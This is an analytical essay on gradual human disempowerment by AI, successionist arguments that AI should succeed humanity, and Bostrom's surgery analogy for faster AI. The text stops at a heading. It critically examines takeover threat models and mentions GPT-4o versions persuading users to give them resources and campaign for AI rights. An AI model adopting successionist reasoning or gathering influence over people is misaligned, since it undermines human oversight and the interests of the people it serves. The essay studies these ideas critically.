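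Being needed has not always given people power. Rulers needed the labour of peasants for thousands of years and mostly treated them badly. People gain power from being needed only if they can act together to withhold what the ruler needs. So if AI replaces people, losing soldiers and police who can refuse an order may matter more than losing taxpayers.

The argument about culture is that ideas have until now needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it usually disappeared with them. AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas themselves, which might let ideas spread even if they do people no good. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now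 adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

This is the weakest of the three cases. Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so it shows that a machine's output can catch on with people, but not that culture can do without a human audience. The comparison with the Indigenous peoples of North America is more persuasive. Modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures have little influence on the states around them. Human culture might flourish in the same way while most of what circulates in the world is made by machines for other machines.

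Losses in one area would make it harder to resist losses in another. A company that replaced its workers could spend some of the savings on lobbying against limits on automation, much as tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. Remedies could also give the state more power over the people it was trying to help. People who had lost their wages would depend more on the state if it supported them, and protecting them from harmful AI-made media would give it more power over what they read and watched. All of this could happen while every AI system followed its instructions, so aligning each system with its owner's wishes would not prevent it.

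### A state that lives on AI companies

A hypothetical democracy collects $120 billion a year, $90 billion from taxes on workers' wages and spending and $30 billion from other taxes on business. Over twenty years, AI systems take over most paid work. For simplicity, total revenue stays the same, but workers' wages and spending now bring in only $12 billion. Four AI companies pay the rest, $27 billion each. The government uses much of this money to give every adult a basic income. Nobody is poorer, and elections still take place on schedule.

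If half the workers had gone on strike for a month under the old system, the treasury would have lost $3.75 billion of its usual $10 billion, or 37.5%. The same strike now costs it $0.5 billion, or 5%. If one of the four AI companies moves abroad, however, the state loses 22.5% of its revenue. Citizens have lost other levers as well:

| Lever | When the state needed workers | When it needs AI companies |
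|---|---|---|
| Strike | Trains and hospitals stop | Machines keep services running |
| Refusal to pay tax | The government runs short of money | Most people receive more from the state than they pay |
| Boycott | Companies lose their main customers | AI companies sell mostly to other firms and the state |
| Refusal of orders | Police and soldiers may side with a crowd | Automated forces do as the government says |
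| Vote | A new government can change course | A new government depends on the same four companies |

Suppose that 70% of voters want to stop the companies from taking river water that farms need. One company threatens to leave, and the finance ministry warns that the basic income would have to fall by a fifth. Officials check the figure with an AI system that the same company supplies, because nobody on the staff can do the calculation any more. The voters can still elect a party that will protect the river, but each of them would lose income as a result. When the company employed thousands of local people and sold them its products, it had more reason to compromise.

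The government has also gained power over the citizens. It can attach conditions to the basic income, and people with no other income will find those conditions hard to refuse.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to a "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its people. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the wealthy, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. But oil does not always have this effect. Norway was an established democracy when companies found oil off its coast in 1969, and it remains one. Strong institutions can evidently survive a large new source of income, especially if they are in place before the money arrives. Norway is an incomplete test, though, because Norwegians still do the country's work, pay substantial taxes and serve in its army.

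The imaginary country could have followed Norway's example and taken a public stake in the AI companies while a strike could still hurt them. Its citizens would then have owned part of the companies as well as receiving a payment.

### Whether owning the capital would keep people in charge

Many people expect ownership to solve the problem. Even if human labour became worthless, people would still own the companies, the land and the machines. They could live off the profits and give the orders, as wealthy shareholders do today.

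Europe's landowning aristocracies were once in a similar position. When the Industrial Revolution began, they held most of the capital and dominated politics, and the new railways and factories needed enormous investment. Yet within one or two centuries they had lost most of their power, in many countries without a violent revolution. The largest gains came from new kinds of property, such as factories, and went mainly to new firms. Outsiders found it hard to invest in these firms early, and many founders funded their growth from profits. Landlords could charge a farmer nearly all of the surplus as rent because they knew roughly what a field would yield, but they couldn't predict what a factory would earn, so the factory owner kept much more.

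Human owners might lose ground to AI systems in the same way. Suppose that people own the whole economy at first and that a tenth of their remaining share passes to AI systems each time the economy doubles in size. After seven doublings, the economy is 128 times as large and people own 48% of it, so they are about 61 times as rich but have lost control of most of the world's resources. After 22 doublings, they own less than 10%.

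The result depends heavily on how much of their share people lose each time the economy doubles. If they lose only a hundredth of it, they still own half after 69 doublings, when the economy would be about 590 billion billion times its original size, so a loss that small would hardly matter. Established owners in earlier economic revolutions lost far more than a hundredth, but they lost it to other people, such as the industrialists who displaced the aristocracy. This history shows that today's rich might lose out to new owners, but it isn't evidence that humanity would lose out to machines. For that to happen, AI systems would have to own property, which the law does not currently allow, or control it in practice.

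Losing control in practice is the more realistic worry. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and can usually do little more than prevent the worst abuses. If AI systems managed a company, worked faster than any person and wrote the reports the board read, the directors might approve every decision without being able to judge any of them.

Ownership is also very unequal. Someone who owns a house and a small pension has little influence as an investor, and many people own less than that. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy quotes, expected robot industries in a completely free market to compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could prevent this for a long time by taxing the robots' output. People without much capital would therefore depend on a state that no longer needed them. Owning capital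 could keep many people comfortable and a few of them powerful, but it would do little to preserve everyone else's influence.

### Whether people would resist

In August 2026, Jedlička objected in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens people's loss of power but none that slows it, as though nobody would notice the change and fight it. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. American screenwriters, for instance, went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Psychologists have also found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to restore it.

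Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of market regulation and workers' rights, while China's Communist Party can control both the companies and the public debate. He thinks the expectation of superhuman AI might be enough to provoke reactions that redirect its development before such AI exists. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

Some of this criticism does not apply to Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička quotes an assumption of "no external disruptions", but it comes from Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model of self-improving AI. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that people might fail because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and automated security forces could put down unrest. Jedlička is right that they say little about how such conflicts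 would unfold.

His historical examples are also less encouraging than they look. The Luddites lost, and he acknowledges that such revolts often had only short-lived direct effects. He expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it. In a country that funded a basic income from AI profits, that group could include most voters.

Resistance has worked where people still had something to withhold. Local opponents of American data centres, for example, could stop projects because the companies needed land and permits. Whether resistance would work later depends on how much people could still withhold. Jedlička accepts that a gradual scenario could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and by then the police might be machines.

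His critique is strongest against the claim that the loss would be worldwide and permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. One large country that kept humans in its key institutions might leave a way back, though rivals that automated faster would put it under pressure. The critique is much weaker against the narrower claim that people in many countries could lose a great deal of influence over several decades.

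### What researchers have measured

Most of the direct evidence concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. The study looked for conversations in which the AI might give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over personal decisions that should reflect their own values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

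Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Some users had clearly acted on what the AI told them. They sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Signs of such regretted actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong.

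The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common over the period, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed. Users rated the risky conversations more favourably than average, so a company that trained its models on such ratings might make the problem worse.

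This study does not measure how much power people have handed over. The researchers looked for signs of dependence, such as users who asked Claude what to do before almost every action, and they counted personal decisions that users delegated, even if those users were happy with the results. But they rated each conversation separately and did not track users across conversations, so they could not tell whether people who delegated decisions were losing the ability to make them.

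Experiments show more directly how readily people defer to AI. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with an optional chatbot, and secretly randomised whether it answered correctly. People who consulted the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half its answers were wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one of the three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

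PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants rejected 42% of wrong AI advice, instead of 20%, when they could earn 20 cents and learned at once whether each answer was right. People may therefore defer less when mistakes have consequences and they find out quickly, but many political and business decisions have large consequences and give no quick feedback. Incentives also do not always help. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants given AI advice became less willing to admit ignorance, even though they had an incentive to be accurate. The AI in that experiment was almost always wrong, so the result is weak evidence about people who use a generally reliable system.

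People do not automatically defer to AI. In the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants ignored the AI in 45–57% of turns. Those who used it as an adviser often made its proposals more cautious, giving up some gains to stay on good terms with the other players. An AI that negotiated on its own did better financially because nobody softened its offers. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on a larger scale in the economy, where a firm that removes the human from a decision may earn more by ignoring things the human cared about.

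Figures on everyday use are mixed. Anthropic's *Economic Index* reports that the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* describes a shift back towards collaboration by November 2025, when people worked with Claude in 52% of conversations and left the work largely to it in 45%. The 39% and the 45% come from different categories, so they do not form a trend. Delegating work, such as making a spreadsheet, also does not necessarily mean giving up a decision.

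*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that most research on people who consult AI about health, law or money records what they say they do or intend to do. Few studies observe whether people rely on AI when a decision has serious consequences.

None of these studies measures whether governments, courts or company boards are giving up decisions. Sharma and colleagues mention that some British members of parliament appear to use AI to write speeches, but that is far less than letting it decide how they vote. The clearest institutional evidence comes from Anthropic, where AI quickly took over more of the research work during 2026, but people could still set the goals and reject the results.

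Kulveit and colleagues propose checking whether humans are losing control of institutions by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money these systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of national income. For the armed forces, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that researchers first need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, since commanders might give up authority in steps too small for anyone to notice.

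## The argument that AI should succeed humanity

People might lose power to AI without anyone wanting it, but successionists think people should welcome that outcome, or at least accept it. They believe AI systems could surpass humans in whatever makes human life valuable, and that trying to keep humanity's place would then be selfish or short-sighted.

People who want AI to succeed humanity disagree about what should happen to the humans. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about creating an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. One biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution, although he expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it would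 be fine if no humans survived. He reasoned that the human spirit would in some sense live on because AI systems have learned from human writing. Other guests were transhumanists, who want to improve people with technology and keep some version of humanity going.

Someone could also want AI systems to run the world while humans go on living in it, which would disempower humans without replacing them. Several successionist arguments support this kind of AI leadership but not human extinction, and their supporters do not always distinguish the two.

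### Nick Land and capitalism as a runaway process

In 1994, while teaching philosophy at the University of Warwick, Land gave a talk titled "Meltdown" that included the line "Nothing human makes it out of the near future". His admirers were still repeating the line to him three decades later, according to The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026).

Land's reasoning starts from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when a room gets too warm so that the temperature hardly changes. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces positive feedback, in which each sound comes back louder until the speaker howls. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* describes capitalism as positive feedback between commerce and industry. Trade pays for machines, the machines make more goods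 to trade, and the profits pay for better machines. Land argues that as this loop tightens, it depends less on anything outside it, including what people want, and he calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master".

He expects the loop to produce an intelligence greater than ours, which will have no further use for us. Governments might try to keep the loop in check, as a thermostat does with temperature, but he thinks they are too slow, because decisions take as long as they ever did and there is less and less time to make them.

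Land also expects a superintelligence to abandon any goals its makers gave it. In blog posts from the 2010s, he argued that the drive to become more intelligent would displace every other aim, because a system that only improved itself would outcompete one that also served somebody else's purpose. This conclusion does not follow, because a system might improve itself to achieve its original goal, just as a chess player can train her memory without losing interest in winning.

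Even if Land is right about where events are heading, he gives people no reason to welcome it. By his own account, the process is nihilistic and grows only for the sake of growth. In Aeon's *The no-human future* (2026), the philosopher Vincent Lê traces Land's changes of position to a lasting wish to attack human self-importance. Around 1988, Land hoped a revolt against capitalism would weaken that self-importance, but by 1993 he had begun to think capitalism's own technology would do so more effectively. But people can stop believing that the universe revolves around them without wanting to die out. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* argues that accelerationism is far too optimistic because it assumes history has a fixed goal that justifies everything that happens on the way there.

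The New Yorker's article describes a gathering in San Francisco where the musician Grimes asked Land whether people could direct AI towards human ends or whether it would eat the universe. He predicted that AI would persuade her that the second outcome was more beautiful. He may be right that it would, but AI could persuade her of this even if it were false.

### Guillaume Verdon and the "will of the universe"

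Verdon, a physicist, helped to start effective accelerationism under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. His argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* relies on the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation". Matter with a supply of energy can rearrange itself to capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder. Verdon concludes that futures in which matter has become good at this are much more likely than others.

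Verdon then argues that living things copy themselves, and that more copies use up energy faster. Intelligence helps them find more energy. In his view, companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence because it sends those resources to the organisms most useful to civilisation. He concludes that people should help this process along. Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and he thinks that intelligence must move into non-biological materials to reach it. He writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

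Verdon bases his case against regulation on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In Verdon's version, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. If every company did equally well, competition would have nothing to select between. Rules that make companies more alike should therefore slow improvement.

But a physical tendency is not good just because it exists. "Fitness" in Fisher's theorem means success at reproducing, and drug-resistant bacteria in a hospital are very fit in that sense. A forest fire turns usable energy into heat much faster than the living forest did. One reader of Verdon's essay imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because he believes the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. His advice would be terrible even if his biology were accurate.

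Verdon replies that a civilisation that tries to stand still will eventually lose to one that adapts, and that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared its own evolutionary offshoots. The first point is reasonable, but it is a reason to keep innovating, not to make way for something else. Humans are glad that earlier species had offshoots because humans are one of them, but the species that died out gained nothing. And if physics favoured these futures as strongly as Verdon believes, there would be little need for a movement to promote them.

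He values something besides energy, since he writes about carrying "the light of consciousness" to the stars. Spreading consciousness is a much better reason to want successors, if they would be conscious.

Many people who use the e/acc label do not want AI to succeed humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that the "techno-capital machine" may be the most pro-human thing there is, because it works for us. Lê finds this incompatible with Land's view that people work for the machine until it can do without them.

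### Richard Sutton and AI systems as children

Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, helped found reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2025. In an interview that September, published as Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he gave four reasons to expect succession: humanity has no single authority or agreed view about how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

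Someone could accept this whole forecast and be horrified by it. Sutton isn't, because he thinks people can regard AI systems as their offspring. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button that switched off a child who did something wrong. Moravec, the roboticist who expected robot industries to price people out of existence, was also untroubled, because he thought of the machines as "mind children".

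The comparison can be turned into an argument:

1. People who create beings with minds as rich as their own owe them roughly what parents owe their children.
2. Parents should guide their children but should not control them for life or stop them from surpassing their parents.
3. Advanced AI systems will have minds as rich as ours.
4. People should therefore not keep permanent control over advanced AI systems, even if those systems end up running the world.

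An obvious objection is that children do not normally kill their parents. They inherit the world because their parents grow old, and most parents would object to being pushed out early. Sutton could reply that the conclusion only covers leadership, and that grown children usually look after their parents. But children do so because of evolution and many years of family life. The comparison with a family is not very reassuring unless AI systems have similar loyalty, and nobody has shown that training produces it.

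The premise about parental control also supports less freedom for AI than it seems to. Parents give up control gradually, as they see how a child behaves, and the police and courts can still restrain the child as an adult. A conscious AI system might deserve the same freedom as a human citizen and still have to obey laws that people helped to write. People could keep a way to stop it from doing serious harm without enslaving it.

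Sutton goes beyond the argument. He told the Journal that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA. He also said that humanity's extinction might be acceptable if people really were holding the universe back, a view that no good parent has to take of their own family.

The philosopher John Danaher uses the same comparison more gently. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, he suggests that creating robotic or other artificial descendants could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This is a reason to add to the human family, and people could act on it while still having children.

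### Larry Page, Daniel Faggella and the charge of speciesism

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls the argument in his book *Life 3.0*, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Page thought people should let digital minds operate without restraint and allow the best minds to win. When Musk disagreed, Page called him a speciesist, someone who treats other beings as less important merely because of their species.

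The argument mixes two claims. The first is that digital minds could matter as much as human ones. If a machine could suffer as a person does, it would be hard to explain why running on silicon should make its suffering count for less. The second is that the best minds should take over, which has nothing to do with opposing prejudice. People who fight racism want equal treatment for everyone, including those who are less clever or less powerful. If greater intelligence gave a mind the right to take over, gifted people would have the right to dispossess their neighbours. Someone who took speciesism seriously would have to protect humans and machines from each other, even if the machines were superior.

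Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, makes a more careful version of the argument. He compares consciousness, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, to a flame, and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He thinks AI might carry the flame much further and have kinds of bliss and moral value that humans cannot imagine. He therefore argues that people should try to build a "worthy successor", and he considers it silly to want to preserve the human species as it is.

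This improves on Page's argument because Faggella says what makes a mind valuable and does not assume that the winner deserves to win. But his torch image explains only why it might be wonderful to create conscious AI systems, not why humans should disappear afterwards, since one torch can light another without going out. In this image, people are also only carriers of something valuable. When a child dies, her parents are not consoled by the birth of a happier child in another town, because they loved her and not the amount of happiness she contained.

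### Derek Shiller's case for artificial replacement

A philosopher has supplied the missing reason for humans to disappear. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017, argues as follows:

1. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations if they can do so at a comparatively low cost to themselves, even if this changes who those future beings are.
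2. People will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives and require fewer resources.
3. The Earth's resources are limited, so supporting humans would leave less for these better lives.
4. Humanity could die out comfortably, at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
5. Once such beings are possible, people should therefore let humanity die out and leave the resources to them.

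Climate change makes the first premise seem less odd. Energy and transport policies affect who meets whom and when people have children, so over a century these policies determine which people are born. Someone born into a ruined climate could not complain that earlier generations had made her worse off, because she would not have existed if they had behaved differently. Most people still think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller concludes that we have reason to prefer future generations with better lives, whoever they turn out to be. He sees no good way to accept this as a reason to avoid harm but not as a reason to make improvements.

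He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He would not stop anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely the "good and decent" thing to do.

Shiller also answers several objections. Some people think hardship gives life depth, but Shiller replies that it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount, and that designers could give artificial beings whatever limitations were good for them. Others would rather improve humans. Shiller expects it to be easier to design a good mind from scratch than to repair one shaped by evolution, and adds that even perfect humans would need farmland. To those who value the diversity that humans add to the world, Shiller replies that artificial beings could be even more diverse,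 and that a few small human communities could remain.

That last concession considerably weakens his conclusion, since humanity has not died out if small human communities remain. The premise about resources is also weak, because if Verdon is right that most free energy lies beyond the solar system, AI systems could leave the Earth to humans and lose almost nothing.

The premise about what people would have to give up is the hardest to accept. Most people want their children and grandchildren to inherit the future, and many would feel that their lives had lost much of their point if they knew they were among the last generations. Shiller thinks they could get used to the idea. But he respects their right to have children, so humanity would die out only if practically everyone agreed to stop having them, since a small minority who kept having large families could repopulate the Earth.

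His argument also gives little support to people who want AI sooner. It applies only once designers can choose an artificial being's character and make sure its life is good, and AI companies cannot yet reliably choose an AI's character. Some accelerationists, such as Matthew Barnett, make the weaker claim that AI replacing humanity would not be an astronomical loss. This claim removes a reason for caution but gives no reason to seek replacement.

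### Whether AI successors would have experiences

If AI systems felt nothing, a world containing only AI systems would have nobody for whom things could go well or badly. Faggella's flame would have gone out, and the AI systems would not have the better lives Shiller describes.

Shiller openly assumes that conscious machines are possible, and gives a brief reason in a footnote. Neurons appear to control everything we do, and engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do, so it should be possible to build a machine that behaves as we do. We believe that other animals have experiences like ours because similar brain processes make them behave like us, and the same reasoning should apply to such a machine.

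This argument is stronger for a close copy of a brain than for the systems that AI companies sell. A language model learns to write about pain from people's descriptions of it, so it can sound human for very different reasons than a brain copy would. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AI systems have nothing resembling them. This doesn't prove that they are unconscious, because nobody knows whether consciousness requires brain waves.

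Asking AI systems whether they are conscious does not help much, because their answers can have causes unrelated to the truth. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit notes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that companies often instruct their models to deny being conscious. Chatbots that do claim to be conscious win people's sympathy and help, so more of them appear.

Verdon thinks the problem will solve itself because intelligent "zombies" without consciousness would lose out to conscious minds, but he offers no evidence for this. Consciousness may have helped animals survive, but engineers often achieve the same result in a different way. Aircraft, for example, fly without flapping their wings. If conscious experience used extra energy without making a system more capable, competition would eliminate it.

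How sure someone would need to be that AI systems are conscious before choosing them over humans depends partly on whether they care about total or average wellbeing. Suppose that the same resources could support either 1,000 humans, whose lives rate 60 on a scale of 100, or 10,000 AI systems, whose lives would rate 90 if they were conscious and 0 if they were not. Someone who cares about the total would compare 60,000 with 900,000 and choose the AI systems if the chance that they were conscious was above about 7%. Someone who cares about the average would compare 60 with 90 and want a chance above about 67%. But both calculations assume that people must choose now. Letting humanity die out would be irreversible, so a society of humans and AI systems could wait to decide until it understood consciousness better.

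Consciousness might not be enough either. Alexander would find AI successors easier to accept if they were clearly separate individuals, and he is not certain that many cooperating AI systems would be more like a nation than a hive mind. He also cares about art, science, philosophy and curiosity. A machine with almost any goal, even making paperclips, would have a reason to study physics, but fewer goals would give it a reason to write music. A successionist can answer that people should choose successors with these qualities, as Faggella's word "worthy" implies. But that answer concedes that greater intelligence is not sufficient, and people would need a way to check for the other qualities before handing anything over.

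### Whether people may prefer their own kind

Some people would object even to a successor with a rich inner life. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery opposes replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her family to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she sees no reason to feel differently about humanity. Opponents usually ask her why only biological humans should have value. She agrees that such a rule would be hard to justify, but her objection does not rely on it.

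She would accept humans evolving into something else over many generations, as apes evolved into humans, if each generation approved of the next. She might even accept a fast and accurate computer simulation of her descendants' evolution, if everyone in it lived a full life. She rejects something closer to a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, then peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

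Successionists reply that people have defended many prejudices in the same way. Shiller says that attachment to one's own species resembles biases in favour of one's own sex, race or subculture, and that a fair judge would try to set it aside. One of Panickssery's readers said that he has a hardwired desire to hurt people who vigorously oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. Biology may explain why we have a preference, but it does not show that we should act on it.

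The comparison with racism is partly right. Racists deny other people rights, safety or respect, which goes beyond feeling close to their own group. A small nation can want its language and its children to survive without denying its neighbours anything. By the same standard, humans can refuse to die out for the sake of better beings, but their preference for humanity does not excuse cruelty to conscious AI systems or treating them as property.

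Shiller's principle that we have a strong reason to bring about the best lives we can would still count against Panickssery. They disagree because she cares about particular people and the descendants they hope to have, while he gives weight to beings who will exist only if someone decides to create them. It is easier to believe that we must treat a conscious machine well after building it than that we must give up our own grandchildren to build it.

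Partiality has limits as an argument, however. Panickssery acknowledges that it would be strange to expect strangers to prefer her family to theirs, and by the same logic she cannot expect AI systems to prefer humans. If every kind of mind may favour its own, humans have a reason to stay in control, but AI systems could justify taking control in the same way. Her argument also would not persuade someone who feels no closer to humans living ten thousand years from now than to machines. She thinks such people are rare and that most humans share her wish to have descendants.

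One reader proposed that people with ordinary values keep everything within a billion light years, and that those who want to fill the universe with the best possible minds get the rest. Another replied that ordinary people do not want to risk everything they care about for someone else's small chance of utopia. The proposal is half a joke, but it shows that if there is room for both humans and AI successors, the two sides have little to disagree about except whether anyone may risk the Earth first.

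### How far the view reaches into AI companies

The evidence about who holds these views comes mostly from events, social media posts and investments, so nobody knows how many people in AI companies share them. According to Vox, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium, as did people from think tanks that influence the American government's AI policy. Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, because the guests knew their opinions were taboo.

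Land has also found an audience in the AI industry. David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, hosted him at a San Francisco mansion, where about a hundred people came to hear him. Afterwards, many of them mentioned working at OpenAI, Anthropic or Midjourney. The New Yorker's reporter was struck by how unsure they seemed about the world they were building.

Attending an event does not mean agreeing with the speaker. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the New York symposium that AI should remain a tool for people, and Faggella joked that he was brave to enter the room. Well-known figures' views on succession are also ambiguous. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* reports that Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint", but Andreessen says he wants machines that serve humans. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor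 Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's computer company, but this might only mean that he opposes regulation and favors efficient chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me", a boast about speed that does not reveal what he thinks should happen to humanity.

Samuel considers successionism highly influential. The Wall Street Journal called it a niche position with some influential believers, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the newspaper that the few people who hold it are in powerful positions. Lanier's description fits the evidence best. Some people who build AI would not mind if it replaced humanity, and wealthy investors have put money into Verdon's company. That is worrying, but it does not show that any major company is trying to replace humanity. Samuel notes that most major companies say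 they want to align AI with human values.

### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Kulveit, whose work on gradual disempowerment describes how people could lose power without a takeover, thinks successionism appeals to people because it relieves two kinds of discomfort. Most people who make AI more capable have heard the arguments that it could end in disaster, yet they carry on, and hardly anyone wants to see themselves as a villain. It is also sad to think that machines will make human achievements irrelevant. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, the people building it are heroes on the winning side of history, and the future will be good.

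Beliefs people already hold can also make the idea more appealing. Campaigns against racism taught them to widen the circle of beings they care about, environmentalism made some of them feel guilty about their species, and two centuries of rising prosperity suggested that new technology usually turns out well.

None of this shows that successionism is false, since people can believe something true because it comforts them. Kulveit thinks it is false but deliberately sets the question aside. One reader objected that he should have answered his opponents before analysing their psychology, and that a very similar essay could explain why people worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about pessimism and accepted that he could have used several examples.

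Kulveit answers successionists only briefly, in an appendix. He says they often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then treat this as support for whatever succession is likely to happen if nobody intervenes. Humans could first become much wiser, individually and together, before deciding whether they want successors at all. Kulveit also warns against mistaking an AI's persuasiveness for moral insight. Some versions of ChatGPT running on the older GPT-4o model had already convinced users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, but few of those users' friends would have wanted GPT-4o to succeed humanity.

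## The argument from the lives that faster AI could save

People who make the humanitarian case for faster AI hope that superintelligence will cure cancer, reverse ageing and end poverty, so they believe that every year of delay means more preventable deaths. Unlike successionists, they do not want machines to rule or replace humanity, but they accept some risk of this for the sake of those benefits.

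Bostrom has worked out this argument in the most detail. This surprised many of his readers, who knew him for warning that AI might wipe out humanity, which he still thinks is possible.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that humanity is not safe without superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. He therefore rejects the comparison that opponents sometimes make between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, since a person can stay safe by declining to play roulette.

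He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a risk of death that is small on any one day but adds up. He could die during the operation, but if it succeeds, he gains many years of better health. He could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but he might die first.

The analogy relies on a person-affecting view of ethics, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill more than eight billion people, but the loss of all later generations does not make it any worse. Bostrom works out what follows from this view without claiming that it is correct, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

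### How he arrives at 97%

In his simplest model, the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. Launching kills everyone immediately with probability x. If people's yearly risk of death, m, stays constant, they live another 1/m years on average.

Bostrom estimates that without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left to live, because global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He assumes that after a successful launch of superintelligence, new treatments would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average before an accident or something similar killed them.

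A year of life may also be better or worse after the launch, so Bostrom gives it a quality q. Writing 0 for life before superintelligence and 1 for life after it, people can expect q0/m0 good years if nobody launches and (1 − x) × q1/m1 if somebody does. The second number is larger if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

If quality of life stays the same, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have left now.

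Bostrom calls these assumptions conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. He does not recommend taking a 97% risk, because the model leaves out the option of waiting and treats the thousandth year of life as being as valuable as the next one. But the result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If people could expect only 60 more years with superintelligence, instead of 40 without it, the limit would be 33%.

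### How long to wait

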